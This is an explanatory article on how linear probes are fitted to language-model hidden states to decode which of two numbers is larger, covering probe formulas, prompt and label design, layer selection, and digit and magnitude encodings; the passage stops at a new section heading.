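# Linear probes for number comparison in language models: where a model encodes which number is larger

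## Linear probes, hidden states and the comparison task

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher fits to the internal states of a neural network without changing the network. It tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in those states can predict some piece of information. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to neuroscience, where researchers fit linear classifiers to brain scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment. In the comparison task, the prompt contains two numbers, and the probe predicts which is larger.

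Number comparison is convenient to probe for because every pair of distinct numbers has one right answer, the answer takes up a single bit, and thousands of pairs are easy to generate. A probe's answer can also differ from the model's. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters often named the wrong number when one of the two was written in scientific notation, but a linear classifier fitted to the same models' hidden states picked the right one far more often.

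### One prompt on its way through a transformer

Before a language model processes a prompt such as "Which is larger, 570 or 580?", a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units in the model's fixed vocabulary. Model families split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models, Google's PaLM and the early Llama models use a separate token for each digit, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. So 570 is three tokens in a Qwen model and one in Llama 3.1.

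Longer numbers complicate this. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model, reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left. The number 57000 becomes 570 followed by 00, and its first token is the same one that represents 570 in the prompt above. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that grouping from the left reduces accuracy in arithmetic, and that adding commas, which force grouping from the right, helps. For a probe, a token's position therefore matters as much as its content, because the size of a number often cannot be determined until the number has ended.

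The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table called the embedding matrix. Each vector has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model whose internals Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) examined in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* to see how it compares numbers. At this stage, the digit 5 has the same vector in 570, 580 and a telephone number.

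What follows is a stack of layers, 28 of them in this model. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), and each part adds a vector to the one already present at every token position. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the update for position i at layer l has this form, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give in full:

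x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + attention(i, l) + MLP(i, l)

The running vector x is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Its value at one token after one layer is a hidden state. The two-number prompts of Hindupur and colleagues are 36 tokens long, so 28 layers produce 1,008 hidden states of 3,584 numbers each, and a researcher can fit a probe at any of them.

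Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several parallel attention heads (again 28 in this model). For each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, applies a linear map to their vectors, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at the current position. Because later positions get no weight, the hidden state at the token 570 in any given layer is the same whether the second number is 580 or 9. A probe placed there can use the size of the first number to guess the answer (990, for example, is larger than most three-digit numbers), but it has no access to the comparison.

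A model can compare two numbers only once it reaches the second one. If each digit is a separate token, the first digits of the second number are not enough. For example, if the first number is 570 and the second begins with 5 and 8, the second could be 58, which is smaller, or 583, which is larger. Hindupur and colleagues therefore measure at a number's last token, where the whole number is first available.

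The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes the results through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate values are its neurons, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 18,944 of them per layer. In this model, one attention head carries the value of the first number to the position of the second, and neurons in the MLP blocks then compute which is larger.

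At the last position of the prompt, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In Llama 3.1, 570 and 580 are single tokens, so their probabilities can be compared directly. In a Qwen model, both answers begin with 5, so the model's choice shows only at the second digit. Hindupur and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs with different leading digits, which make up about 90% of two-digit pairs.

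Training a language model adjusts all these matrices so that the token that actually comes next in a large body of text gets a high score. The model's last step is thus a linear classifier over tokens. A comparison probe is another linear classifier on the same kind of vector, but it predicts a label the researcher chooses instead of the next token. Yuchi and colleagues applied theirs to the last token of the prompt, which comes after both numbers. Before the first layer, that token has the same vector for every pair of numbers, so no classifier could do better than guess there. Elhage and colleagues make the general point with a model that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one because nothing has brought in information from other tokens.

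### Alain and Bengio's probes

The method goes back to image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wanted to know what each layer of a network contributes, and proposed to fit a separate classifier to each layer's output, much as one might put thermometers in different parts of a building. If h is the vector of features at some layer, the probe computes

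softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights for each class and b one constant for each class. Alain and Bengio choose W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct class. Training normally sends a correction signal, the gradient, backwards through the whole network. They block it at the point where the probe attaches, so that fitting the probe changes the probe and nothing else.

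Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the procedure can't get stuck in a bad local minimum, and a poor score reflects the features rather than an unlucky run. With too many features, however, a probe can fit even random labels, so a good score can be misleading; control tasks are one way to measure this. With just two classes, such as "first is larger" and "second is larger", the formula reduces to logistic regression, with a single weight vector w and a prediction that depends on whether w·h + b is above or below zero. If the target is a quantity rather than a class, the probe can use linear regression instead. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) fits one such probe per layer to recover the logarithm of a number.

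Alain and Bengio began from something that looks like a paradox. A network computes each layer from the one before it, so no layer can hold more information about the input than its predecessor. The data processing inequality states this formally: if Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. On this measure the raw input is the best layer of all. Yet probes did better on later layers. The resolution is that information and usable information are different things, and Alain and Bengio illustrate it with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help anyone get away from the lion in time. A linear probe measures something of the second kind: whether a weighted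 sum is enough to extract the label.

In a transformer, the inequality holds for a layer's hidden states at all token positions taken together, but not for a single position, because attention can bring in information from other positions. A comparison probe on the last token can therefore improve from one layer to the next for two reasons, which the accuracy curve alone cannot distinguish. Information about the numbers may have only just reached that position, or it may have already been there and only now taken a form that a linear classifier can use.

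They tested the idea on three image networks. The smallest had four layers and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Before any training, its random layers cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%, so a high probe score alone is not enough to conclude that a network learned something from training. After training, the error fell at every step through the network, with one small exception.

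The other two networks, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input got 99% of images wrong. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers, about 77% halfway through and 31% at the last block, rising only once, by one percentage point. The error also fell smoothly in Inception v3, where each probe used only 1,000 randomly chosen features. Linear separability, the degree to which a flat boundary can divide the classes, thus rose with depth almost without exception.

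Probes can also reveal layers that do nothing. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a deliberately poor design, in which a shortcut bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully and its loss showed no sign of a fault, but probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

Separability rises regularly through the layers, even though the training objective does not directly require it in the middle ones. Their explanation is that the last layer feeds a linear classifier, so training forces that layer to make the classes linearly separable, and any separability in the earlier layers is a by-product. They still found the regularity surprising and thought it deserved a deeper investigation.

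### Why accuracy on a comparison need not rise to the last layer

In those experiments, the probes predicted the same labels the network was trained on, which for ResNet-50 were the ImageNet classes. A language model is trained to predict the next token, not the label "second is larger", so training pushes its last layer to make the next token linearly readable.

Pairs in the same class can require different output tokens. The pairs (570, 580) and (120, 310) both belong to the class "second is larger", but at the end of the prompt the final hidden state must favour 580 for one and 310 for the other. This requirement does not force the two states onto the same side of a single boundary. With a Yes-or-No prompt such as "Is 580 larger than 570?", all the correct answers in a class share one output token, so the model's own readout must separate the classes if it is to answer well. The wording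 of the question therefore affects how far Alain and Bengio's explanation applies. When a model answers wrongly, its last layer favours the wrong token, so the requirement has not been met, though the layer may still contain other information.

Experiments on other labels support this. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, make the same point about the original result, which came from networks trained for one task, and suggest that a model meant to serve many tasks need not have its best features at the end. Across more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models, they found that the final layer's residual stream was a poor default. For language models, a fixed reading point about 60% of the way up recovered on average 86% of the gain from an exhaustive search over layers and components. Skean,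 Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, ran 32 text-embedding tasks and found that some intermediate layer beat the last in nearly every one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. They suspect that the last layer becomes too specialised in the pretraining objective. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, the middle layers also best predict whether a statement is true in small models such as Llama-3-8B.

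None of these studies probed for number comparison, and Odonnat and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a text, whereas a comparison probe usually takes a single token, so the 60% figure should not be used to predict a comparison probe's accuracy. Accuracy also need not drop in the later layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a comparison made halfway through the model could still be readable at the last layer. Finding the layer where it is most readable requires measuring each model separately.

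### Decodable, computed, used

Suppose a comparison probe gets 95% of new pairs right at some layer. Saying that the model "knows" which number is larger conflates three questions that have different answers and require different kinds of evidence.

A linear probe tests only whether the comparison can be decoded from the hidden state by a weighted sum. If the probe does well on pairs that weren't used to fit it, the comparison is linearly decodable at that layer and token. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information might be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

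A linear probe can succeed on a hidden state even if the model has not yet compared the two numbers. If the state encodes both sizes, the probe can subtract one from the other and check the sign. Hindupur and colleagues found such a state in layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after the attention block and before the MLP block. Both numbers are present there, and a linear boundary already separates cases where the first is larger from cases where the second is larger, but the model makes its own comparison later. Neurons in the layer 14 MLP block compare the numbers only within limited ranges, and neurons in the layer 15 MLP block combine these partial results into a comparison that holds over the whole range. A probe placed before both blocks would score well, but its score would not prove that the model had finished the comparison.

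A model may compare two numbers and encode the result in its residual stream without using that result in any later step. Its answer may instead depend on something else, such as which number came last. Yuchi and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own work: "Probing reveals representation, not usage". To test whether the model uses the result, an experimenter has to change part of the hidden state while the model is running, for instance by substituting the corresponding part from a prompt where the other number is larger, and see whether the answer changes. A probe only reads the hidden state, so even a perfectly accurate probe can't show whether the answer depends on what it reads.

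## How a comparison probe is built and trained

To build a comparison probe, a researcher writes number pairs into prompts, runs the frozen model on them, saves the hidden states and fits a small classifier for each layer. Fitting is quick. On a single A100 graphics card, Yuchi and colleagues extracted the hidden states for their whole dataset in a few hours, then fitted and tested the probes for each model in about 40 minutes. Most of the choices that determine what a probe measures are made before fitting.

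### Number pairs and templates

Yuchi and colleagues drew 1,400 pairs of numbers for each length from two to nine digits, 11,200 in all. In each pair they converted one number, chosen at random, to scientific notation, so 570 and 580 might become 5.7 × 10^2 and 580. They put every pair into the same template, "Q: Which is larger, {a} or {b}? A:", and used 8,000 prompts to fit the probes, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing. They added one solved example before the question when the models had to answer in words, but left it out for the probes to measure what a model encodes without a demonstration. The probe scores and answer scores therefore come from slightly different prompts.

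Hindupur and colleagues used a smaller and more uniform set of 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers. Each pair appears in both orders, in prompts that end with text such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Because all the numbers have the same length, the second number always ends at the same token position.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses statements instead of questions to test whether language models encode the truth of a sentence. Two of its datasets compare numbers. One contains statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the other uses "smaller" instead of "larger". The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which leaves 45. Each dataset includes every ordered pair of different numbers once, so it has 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements, half of them true. Marks and Tegmark left out small numbers because one and ten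 are much farther apart in LLaMA-13B's hidden states than fifty and sixty, and these large differences would have hidden everything else in their plots.

Including each pair in both orders, as (570, 580) and (580, 570), balances the two classes exactly. Both classes then contain the same pairs, so a property that ignores order, such as the sum of the two numbers or the gap between them, cannot help predict the label. The size of the first number can still help, because a large first number is more likely to be the larger of the two.

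The two orders of a pair are not independent examples, so they should both go in the training set or both in the test set. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of the statements, so about four in five test statements had their reversal in the training set. Their test accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well the probe handles pairs it has not seen in either order, and even weaker evidence of how well it handles new numbers.

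### Which token to read

The model processes each prompt once, and the researcher saves the hidden state at a chosen token after every layer. The two usual choices are the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt.

In the prompts of Hindupur and colleagues, the second number and the last token are only a couple of tokens apart, but their hidden states can hold different information. The hidden state at the second number also carries the token just processed, such as the final digit. Marks and Tegmark had this problem with statements about cities. When they read the hidden state at the last word of each statement, the largest differences sometimes came from the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. They read it at the full stop instead, which is the same token in every statement. The last token of a question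 prompt is also the same each time, but by then the model is close to producing its answer, so a probe there may pick up the answer rather than the comparison.

The order of the prompt determines whether the hidden states at the numbers can depend on the question. In "Which is larger, 570 or 580?", the question comes first, so the hidden state at 580 can depend on it. If the numbers come first, their hidden states cannot depend on the question, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. Any comparison a probe decodes at the second number must then be available there regardless of the question.

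### Which label to predict

If every prompt has the form "Is a greater than b?", the correct answer is Yes exactly when the first number is larger. The labels "first is larger" and "the answer is Yes" therefore agree on every example, and training a probe on either label gives the same probe. Accuracy on these prompts cannot show whether that probe depends on the comparison or on the answer.

Adding the question "Is a less than b?" separates the two labels:

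| Prompt | First is larger | The answer is Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is 580 greater than 570? | 1 | 1 |
| Is 570 greater than 580? | 0 | 0 |
| Is 580 less than 570? | 1 | 0 |
| Is 570 less than 580? | 0 | 1 |

The comparison label and the Yes/No answer label now agree on half the prompts and disagree on the rest, so a direction that encodes only one of them predicts the other no better than chance.

The mixed set also allows a stricter test. If a hidden state encodes only the comparison along one direction and the wording ("greater" or "less") along another, the four prompts form the corners of a parallelogram, with the two Yes prompts at opposite corners. A straight line can put at most three of the four on the correct side, so a linear probe for Yes could not exceed 75% accuracy. If the probe scores well above that, the hidden state must encode more than these two separate features.

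The question "Which is larger, a or b?" has the same problem as a yes/no question, because the label "first is larger" always coincides with "the correct answer is the number named first". This applies to the prompts of Yuchi and colleagues and to those of Hindupur and colleagues, who ask only for the maximum. Adding questions about the smaller number would separate the two labels in these prompts too.

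Marks and Tegmark label each statement as true or false. In their "larger than" dataset, a statement is true when the first number is larger, and in their "smaller than" dataset, when it is smaller. They plotted both datasets using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most, without using the labels. In LLaMA-2-7B, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for the two datasets. In LLaMA-2-70B, they separated in the same direction for both.

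A direction that encodes whether the first number is larger would produce the 13B pattern. Statements whose first number is larger would lie on one side, which would therefore hold the true "larger than" statements and the false "smaller than" ones. Marks and Tegmark propose an explanation of this kind, in which a feature correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other, but they do not identify the feature for numbers. The shared direction in the 70B model fits truth better than comparison. But these plots show only the largest sources of variation, so the 70B model may well have a comparison direction too, and the 13B model may have a less prominent truth direction.

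Combining the datasets also changed what a truth probe learned. On "larger than" statements alone, "true" and "first is larger" are the same label. Probes trained on both datasets were more accurate on unrelated statements than probes trained on one, and in the two larger models they exceeded 95% accuracy on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. To train a probe for the comparison instead of truth, a researcher can use the same mixture and label each statement by which number is larger.

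### Three formulas

Let h be a saved hidden state, labeled 1 if the first number, a, is larger than the second, b. The three common probes all predict that a is larger when the score w·h + b0 is positive, but they differ in how the weights w and the constant b0 are set.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

P(a > b) = σ(w·h + b0), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

It then chooses the weights that minimise

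−Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)] + ‖w‖² / (2γ)

where y is the label and the sum runs over the training examples. The last term is an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and a smaller γ makes it stronger. Yuchi and colleagues set γ to 1. The method assumes that the logarithm of the odds, P / (1 − P), is a linear function of the hidden state, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the two classes. The penalty matters because a hidden state has thousands of entries. If some boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the unpenalised loss can always fall a little further as the weights grow, and the fit never settles.

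The difference-of-means probe needs only the average hidden state of each class. If μ1 is the mean where the first number is larger and μ2 the mean where the second is larger, then

w = μ1 − μ2

b0 = −w·(μ1 + μ2) / 2

The constant places the boundary at the midpoint between the means, so the probe assigns each new hidden state to the nearer mean. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) calls this probe training-free because it needs no optimisation. The boundary is optimal if both classes are equally common and form round, normally distributed clouds of the same size. In practice, hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others.

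The ridge classifier treats classification as regression. It codes the labels as +1 and −1 and minimises

Σ (y − w·h − b0)² + λ‖w‖²

If H is the matrix with one centred hidden state per row and y the column of centred labels, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models encode word forms, uses the version for any number of classes. The squared error assumes that the scores in each class gather around their target. A pair such as (990, 120) could have a score of +5, which is on the correct side, and the ridge classifier would still count it as a large error because the target is +1. Logistic regression would give it almost no loss.

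Hindupur and colleagues used a ridge classifier, which penalizes large weights. They held out 20% of their 2,000 prompts, which left 1,600 examples for fitting 3,584 weights, so without the penalty the probe could have fitted even random labels. They tried 13 values of the penalty strength λ between 0.01 and 10,000 and chose one by leave-one-out validation, which predicts each example using a probe fitted to the others.

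The ridge classifier and the difference of means are closely related. With n training examples, a little algebra shows that the ridge direction is proportional to

(Σ + (λ/n) I)⁻¹ (μ1 − μ2)

where Σ now stands for the covariance matrix, which records how much the hidden states vary within each class and in which directions. When λ is very large, the identity matrix dominates and the result points along the plain difference of means. When λ is close to zero, the result is the difference of means corrected for the covariance, which statisticians know as linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark use this corrected version when the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, and the plain version otherwise.

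### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of thousands, and the class means were (3, 1) for "first is larger" and (1, 2) for "second is larger". The difference-of-means direction is

w = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

The midpoint between (3, 1) and (1, 2) is (2, 1.5). Its dot product with w = (2, −1) is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1.5 = 2.5, so b0 = −2.5. If a new prompt gives the hidden state (2.5, 2), its score is 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 2 − 2.5 = 0.5. The score is positive, so the probe predicts "first is larger". The new state is also closer to (3, 1), the "first is larger" point, than to (1, 2), with squared distances of 1.25 and 2.25.

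Suppose the two entries are uncorrelated within each class, with a variance of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. A difference in the first entry is then weaker evidence because that entry varies more. Multiplying w by the inverse covariance divides each of its entries by the corresponding variance, which gives (0.5, −1), or (1, −2) after doubling. The dot product with this direction is 2 − 3 = −1 for the midpoint and 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 for the new point. The new point's value is lower, so the corrected probe predicts "second is larger".

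Both probes use the same means and the same new point. If the classes are equally common and normally distributed, the plain probe classifies about 73% of points correctly and the corrected probe about 76%, even though their directions are 37 degrees apart.

### When the probes disagree

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression agrees with the corrected difference of means under ideal conditions, namely unlimited data and two normally distributed classes with the same covariance. The plain difference of means generally points in a different direction when the hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. They argue that it may still be the better guess at the direction a model uses. Suppose a model encodes the comparison along one direction and the sum of the two numbers along another, and the two are not perpendicular. Variation in the sum then interferes with reading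 the comparison, and logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel the interference. This improves the classification but moves w away from the direction in which the model encodes the comparison. The sum does not affect the difference of means if its average is the same in both classes, as it is when every pair appears in both orders.

The directions can differ far more than in the worked example. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, and fitted probes to predict which the model would follow. At its best layer, the plain difference of means reached 81% accuracy, logistic regression 92% and the corrected difference of means 97%. They compared the directions by absolute cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over the layers,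 it was 0.30 between logistic regression and the corrected version, 0.07 between logistic regression and the plain version, and 0.02 between the plain and corrected versions. The task was not number comparison, but Yuchi and colleagues probed a model of the same size and family.

Logistic regression is a more flexible way to fit a probe than the difference of means, but it does not always predict better on new material. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two methods on medical questions written in several styles. Their scores were close except on note-style text, where the difference of means did better in all four models.

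The choice of probe matters even more when a researcher wants to change the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to the "larger than" statements, then shifted the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B along them while the model judged statements about Spanish words. The difference-of-means direction moved the model's judgements 71% to 79% of the way from false to true or from true to false, compared with 27% to 28% for the logistic regression direction. A claim to have found "the comparison direction" in a model is therefore incomplete unless it includes the method used to find it.

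### Choosing the layer and reporting accuracy

Fitting produces one probe for each layer, or for each combination of layer and token. If a researcher tests them all and reports the highest score, that score is biased upwards, because the top probe did well partly by chance on those particular examples. For example, if 28 useless probes each have a true accuracy of 50% and are tested on 400 prompts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 28 would score about 55% on average, and the best of all 1,008 combinations of layer and token would score about 58%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, which reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

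Choosing the layer on validation data and measuring accuracy once on the test data avoids inflating the reported accuracy. Yuchi and colleagues describe this procedure for their magnitude probes, which predict the size of a single number, but do not explain how they chose the layer for the comparison accuracies in their main results. Choosing the best of some 30 layers on the test set would make little difference here, adding about one percentage point at most, because the standard error is about half a point with 1,600 test prompts and an accuracy near 95%.

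Every other quantity that a researcher estimates from the data should also come from the training set alone. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a study of what successful decoding can show about a language model, uses only the training examples to choose the ridge penalty and to compute the directions and the input scaling.

Hindupur and colleagues reported the held-out accuracy of their comparison probes at every layer and token they examined, so they did not have to choose a layer. Marks and Tegmark chose a layer for their probes by replacing hidden states from a prompt containing a false statement with those from a prompt containing a true one, and recording where this changed the model's answer. One group of influential hidden states was at the end of the statement, and they fitted their probes at the latest layer in that group, which was layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. They did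 not use probe accuracy to choose the layer, so the choice could not inflate the accuracy they reported.

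## How the size of each number is encoded

To compare 570 and 580, a model needs some representation of both sizes. Magnitude probes predict the size of one number at a time, usually from the hidden state at its last token. In every model discussed here, these probes recover approximate sizes but often not exact ones, and researchers disagree about why. A model might encode size as one noisy quantity, or it might encode each digit separately, in which case the probe combines the digits into a rough size.

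### Regression on the logarithm

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B addition questions such as "What is the sum of 570 and 580?". Both numbers in a question had the same length, from two to ten digits. They wrote 1,000 questions for each length and fitted the probes on 80% of them. For each layer, a ridge regression predicted the base-2 logarithm of a number from the hidden state at its last digit. Other probes predicted the model's own answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

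The regression predicts the logarithm of each number because the numbers span nine orders of magnitude, and a regression on the raw values would depend almost entirely on the longest ones. So "linearly" in the paper's title means that a weighted sum of the hidden state gives the logarithm of the number. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites the paper as evidence for a linear scale over a logarithmic one, but all the experiments in the cited paper used the logarithm.

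The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, though slightly less in the late layers. R², the share of the target's variance that a probe explains, was also high throughout. But R² is a lenient measure for this dataset. If numbers of each length are spread evenly over their range, a probe that recovered only how many digits a number has, and always guessed a typical size for that length, would still reach an R² of about 0.99. This is because sizes differ far more between lengths than within one. The probe's guesses would typically be off by a factor of about 1.8, and only about 1% would be within 1% of the true number.

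The probe on the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B behaved somewhat like this. Its predictions for numbers of the same length fell into horizontal bands when plotted against the true values. At layer 10 the predictions were close to the true values, and at layer 30 they were noisy again. Zhu, Dai and Sui conjecture that the model first estimates a number's size from its length in tokens and then refines the estimate. To check that their probes recovered more than length, they trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the two in the prompt. These did consistently worse than the probes for the real numbers.

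The share of predictions within 1% of the true number, a stricter measure, stayed below 50% at every layer of all three models. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 hidden units brought no clear improvement. The 13B model's probes were no better than the 7B model's. Mistral-7B did best on every measure and was also better at addition. For eight-digit numbers, Zhu, Dai and Sui also probed each digit for the value up to that point, such as 123 at the third digit of 12345678. The share within 1% fell as this value gained digits.

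### From an error in log2 to a relative error

If a probe's prediction of log2(x) is off by e, its estimate of the number is x × 2^e. Yuchi and colleagues convert this into a relative error with the formula

relative error = 2^|e| − 1

An error of 1 in log2 means the estimate is twice or half the true number, and the formula gives 100% for both. For small errors, the formula gives about 0.69 × |e|, so the error must be at most 0.0144 for the estimate to be within 1%. The same log2 error is a larger absolute error for larger numbers. For example, with an error of 0.033, an estimate of 580 is off by about 13, and an estimate of 580 million is off by about 13 million.

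On the synthetic prompts, which mix ordinary and scientific notation, the best probe for Mistral-7B had a median relative error of about 2.3%, or 0.033 in log2. The log2 values of 570 and 580 differ by only 0.025, so a typical error in one estimate is larger than the gap between the two numbers. Yuchi and colleagues found that comparing two decoded sizes was no better than guessing for pairs this close.

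### Other notations and ordinary text

The probe with the 2.3% error was trained on both notations together and reached an R² above 0.998. Probes trained on one notation transferred poorly to the other. A probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. Yuchi and colleagues attribute this to training on only one notation, which leaves the probe's weights underdetermined. A hidden state has thousands of entries, so many different sets of weights predict decimals about equally well, and there is no reason to expect most of them to work on scientific notation.

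Training a probe on both decimals and scientific notation narrows the set of directions it can learn, but success on the mixture does not prove that the model encodes size along the same direction for both. If the model uses a different direction for each notation, a single set of probe weights can add the readings from the two directions, and the probe would still score well on the mixture.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found a related separation between digits and words. They compared hidden states in models including BERT and Qwen2.5-Math for the numbers one to nine in short sentences, written as "3" or "three". Digits and words occupied different regions, but the numbers were arranged similarly within each. The models also used largely different directions for different tasks. For most pairs of tasks, the main directions of one accounted for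 less than 20% of the variation in the other, although a linear map could usually align them well. A size direction fitted on addition prompts may therefore be a poor match for the one in comparison prompts, at least for these small numbers.

Text from scientific papers was harder still. Yuchi and colleagues passed whole arXiv papers through Mistral-7B and collected 5,000 decimals and numbers in scientific notation, 500 of which they kept for testing. The best probe had a median relative error of 19.06% but an R² of only 0.51, so some of the errors must have been very large. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the model may encode numbers with different roles in a text along different directions, which one linear probe cannot combine.

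Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found a similar gap with a different kind of probe. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on synthetic mathematical prompts worked on similar prompts but transferred poorly to ordinary sentences, while probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on both. So the 2.3% error is best read as the precision available in one prompt format.

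### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the mistakes models make in arithmetic. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. A model that added noisy estimates of the numbers' sizes would make mostly small errors, such as 831 or 834 for 833, but Llama 3 8B was more likely to produce answers such as 633 or 823.

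They therefore probed for each digit separately. Their probe places the ten digits at equal distances around a circle, so that the target for digit d is the point

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

A linear regression predicts both coordinates of a point from the hidden state, and the point's angle gives the digit. For 375, separate probes predict 3, 7 and 5. Only the last step, converting the point to an angle, is nonlinear.

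When each number up to 2,000 was entered alone as a prompt, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers from the third onwards. At Mistral 7B's best layer, they got 100% right. Llama 3 8B uses one token for each number up to 999, so its tokenizer does not supply the digits separately, and the model must have learned them from text. Without any training on words, the probes also decoded 68.6% of the number words from zero to fifty, such as "twenty-two", at the best layer.

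For comparison, Levy and Geva trained probes to predict the digits of the same numbers in other bases. Accuracy in the two models was 67% and 72% for base 5, and below 20% for most other bases. Probes that placed all 2,000 numbers on a single circle almost never found the exact number, but this test was much harder because neighbouring points were only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for ten digits. Base 9 is a fairer comparison with base 10, because its points are 40 degrees apart and its numbers have about as many digits. Accuracy for base 9 was 7% to 8%, so the high accuracy for base 10 reflects something specific to decimal digits.

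They also suggest that a digit code might be useful because small errors don't change the number. If a model stores 120 as a single quantity, a 1% error turns it into 121. If it stores each of the three digits on its own circle, a 1% error is too small to change any digit, and a later layer can remove the error.

### Changing the size and changing the digits

Zhu, Dai and Sui tested whether the size direction affects the answer. They took the probe that predicts the model's answer and added its direction to the hidden states of Mistral-7B in layers 14 to 19 as the model solved four-digit additions. The answer became larger in 73% of cases, far more often than when they only scaled the hidden state. The direction therefore has some effect on the answer, but because any increase counted as a success, the test provides little evidence about whether the direction encodes a specific value. When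 Levy and Geva adapted this linear method to aim for a particular number, the model produced that number less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva intervened on one digit at a time in prompts of the form "375 + 0 =". In the hidden state of Llama 3 8B at layer 3, they reversed the sign of both coordinates of the digit's point on its circle. This moves the point halfway round, which adds 5 to the digit modulo 10, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and about half of all answers were close to it. A random number from the same range would be right 0.1% of the time. So the circles affect the answer, but most flips did not have the full intended effect. Levy and Geva give two possible reasons: the model may hold other, redundant representations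 of the number, or some information may have moved to later tokens before layer 3.

One experiment by Zhu, Dai and Sui also favours a digit code. They ran Mistral-7B on 5678 + 1234, and replaced the hidden state at a single digit of 5678 with the one from a prompt that had 9999 instead. A probe can decode the value so far, 99, from the hidden state at the second digit of 9999. But when they replaced the hidden state at the 6 with this one, the model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, as if only the 6 had changed to a 9. Replacing hidden states at words between the numbers had almost no effect, even though probes could decode the numbers there.

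All these experiments used addition, where every digit of the answer must be correct. A model only has to determine the order of two numbers to compare them, so it could use their approximate sizes for comparison and their digits for addition.

### Numbers on a helix

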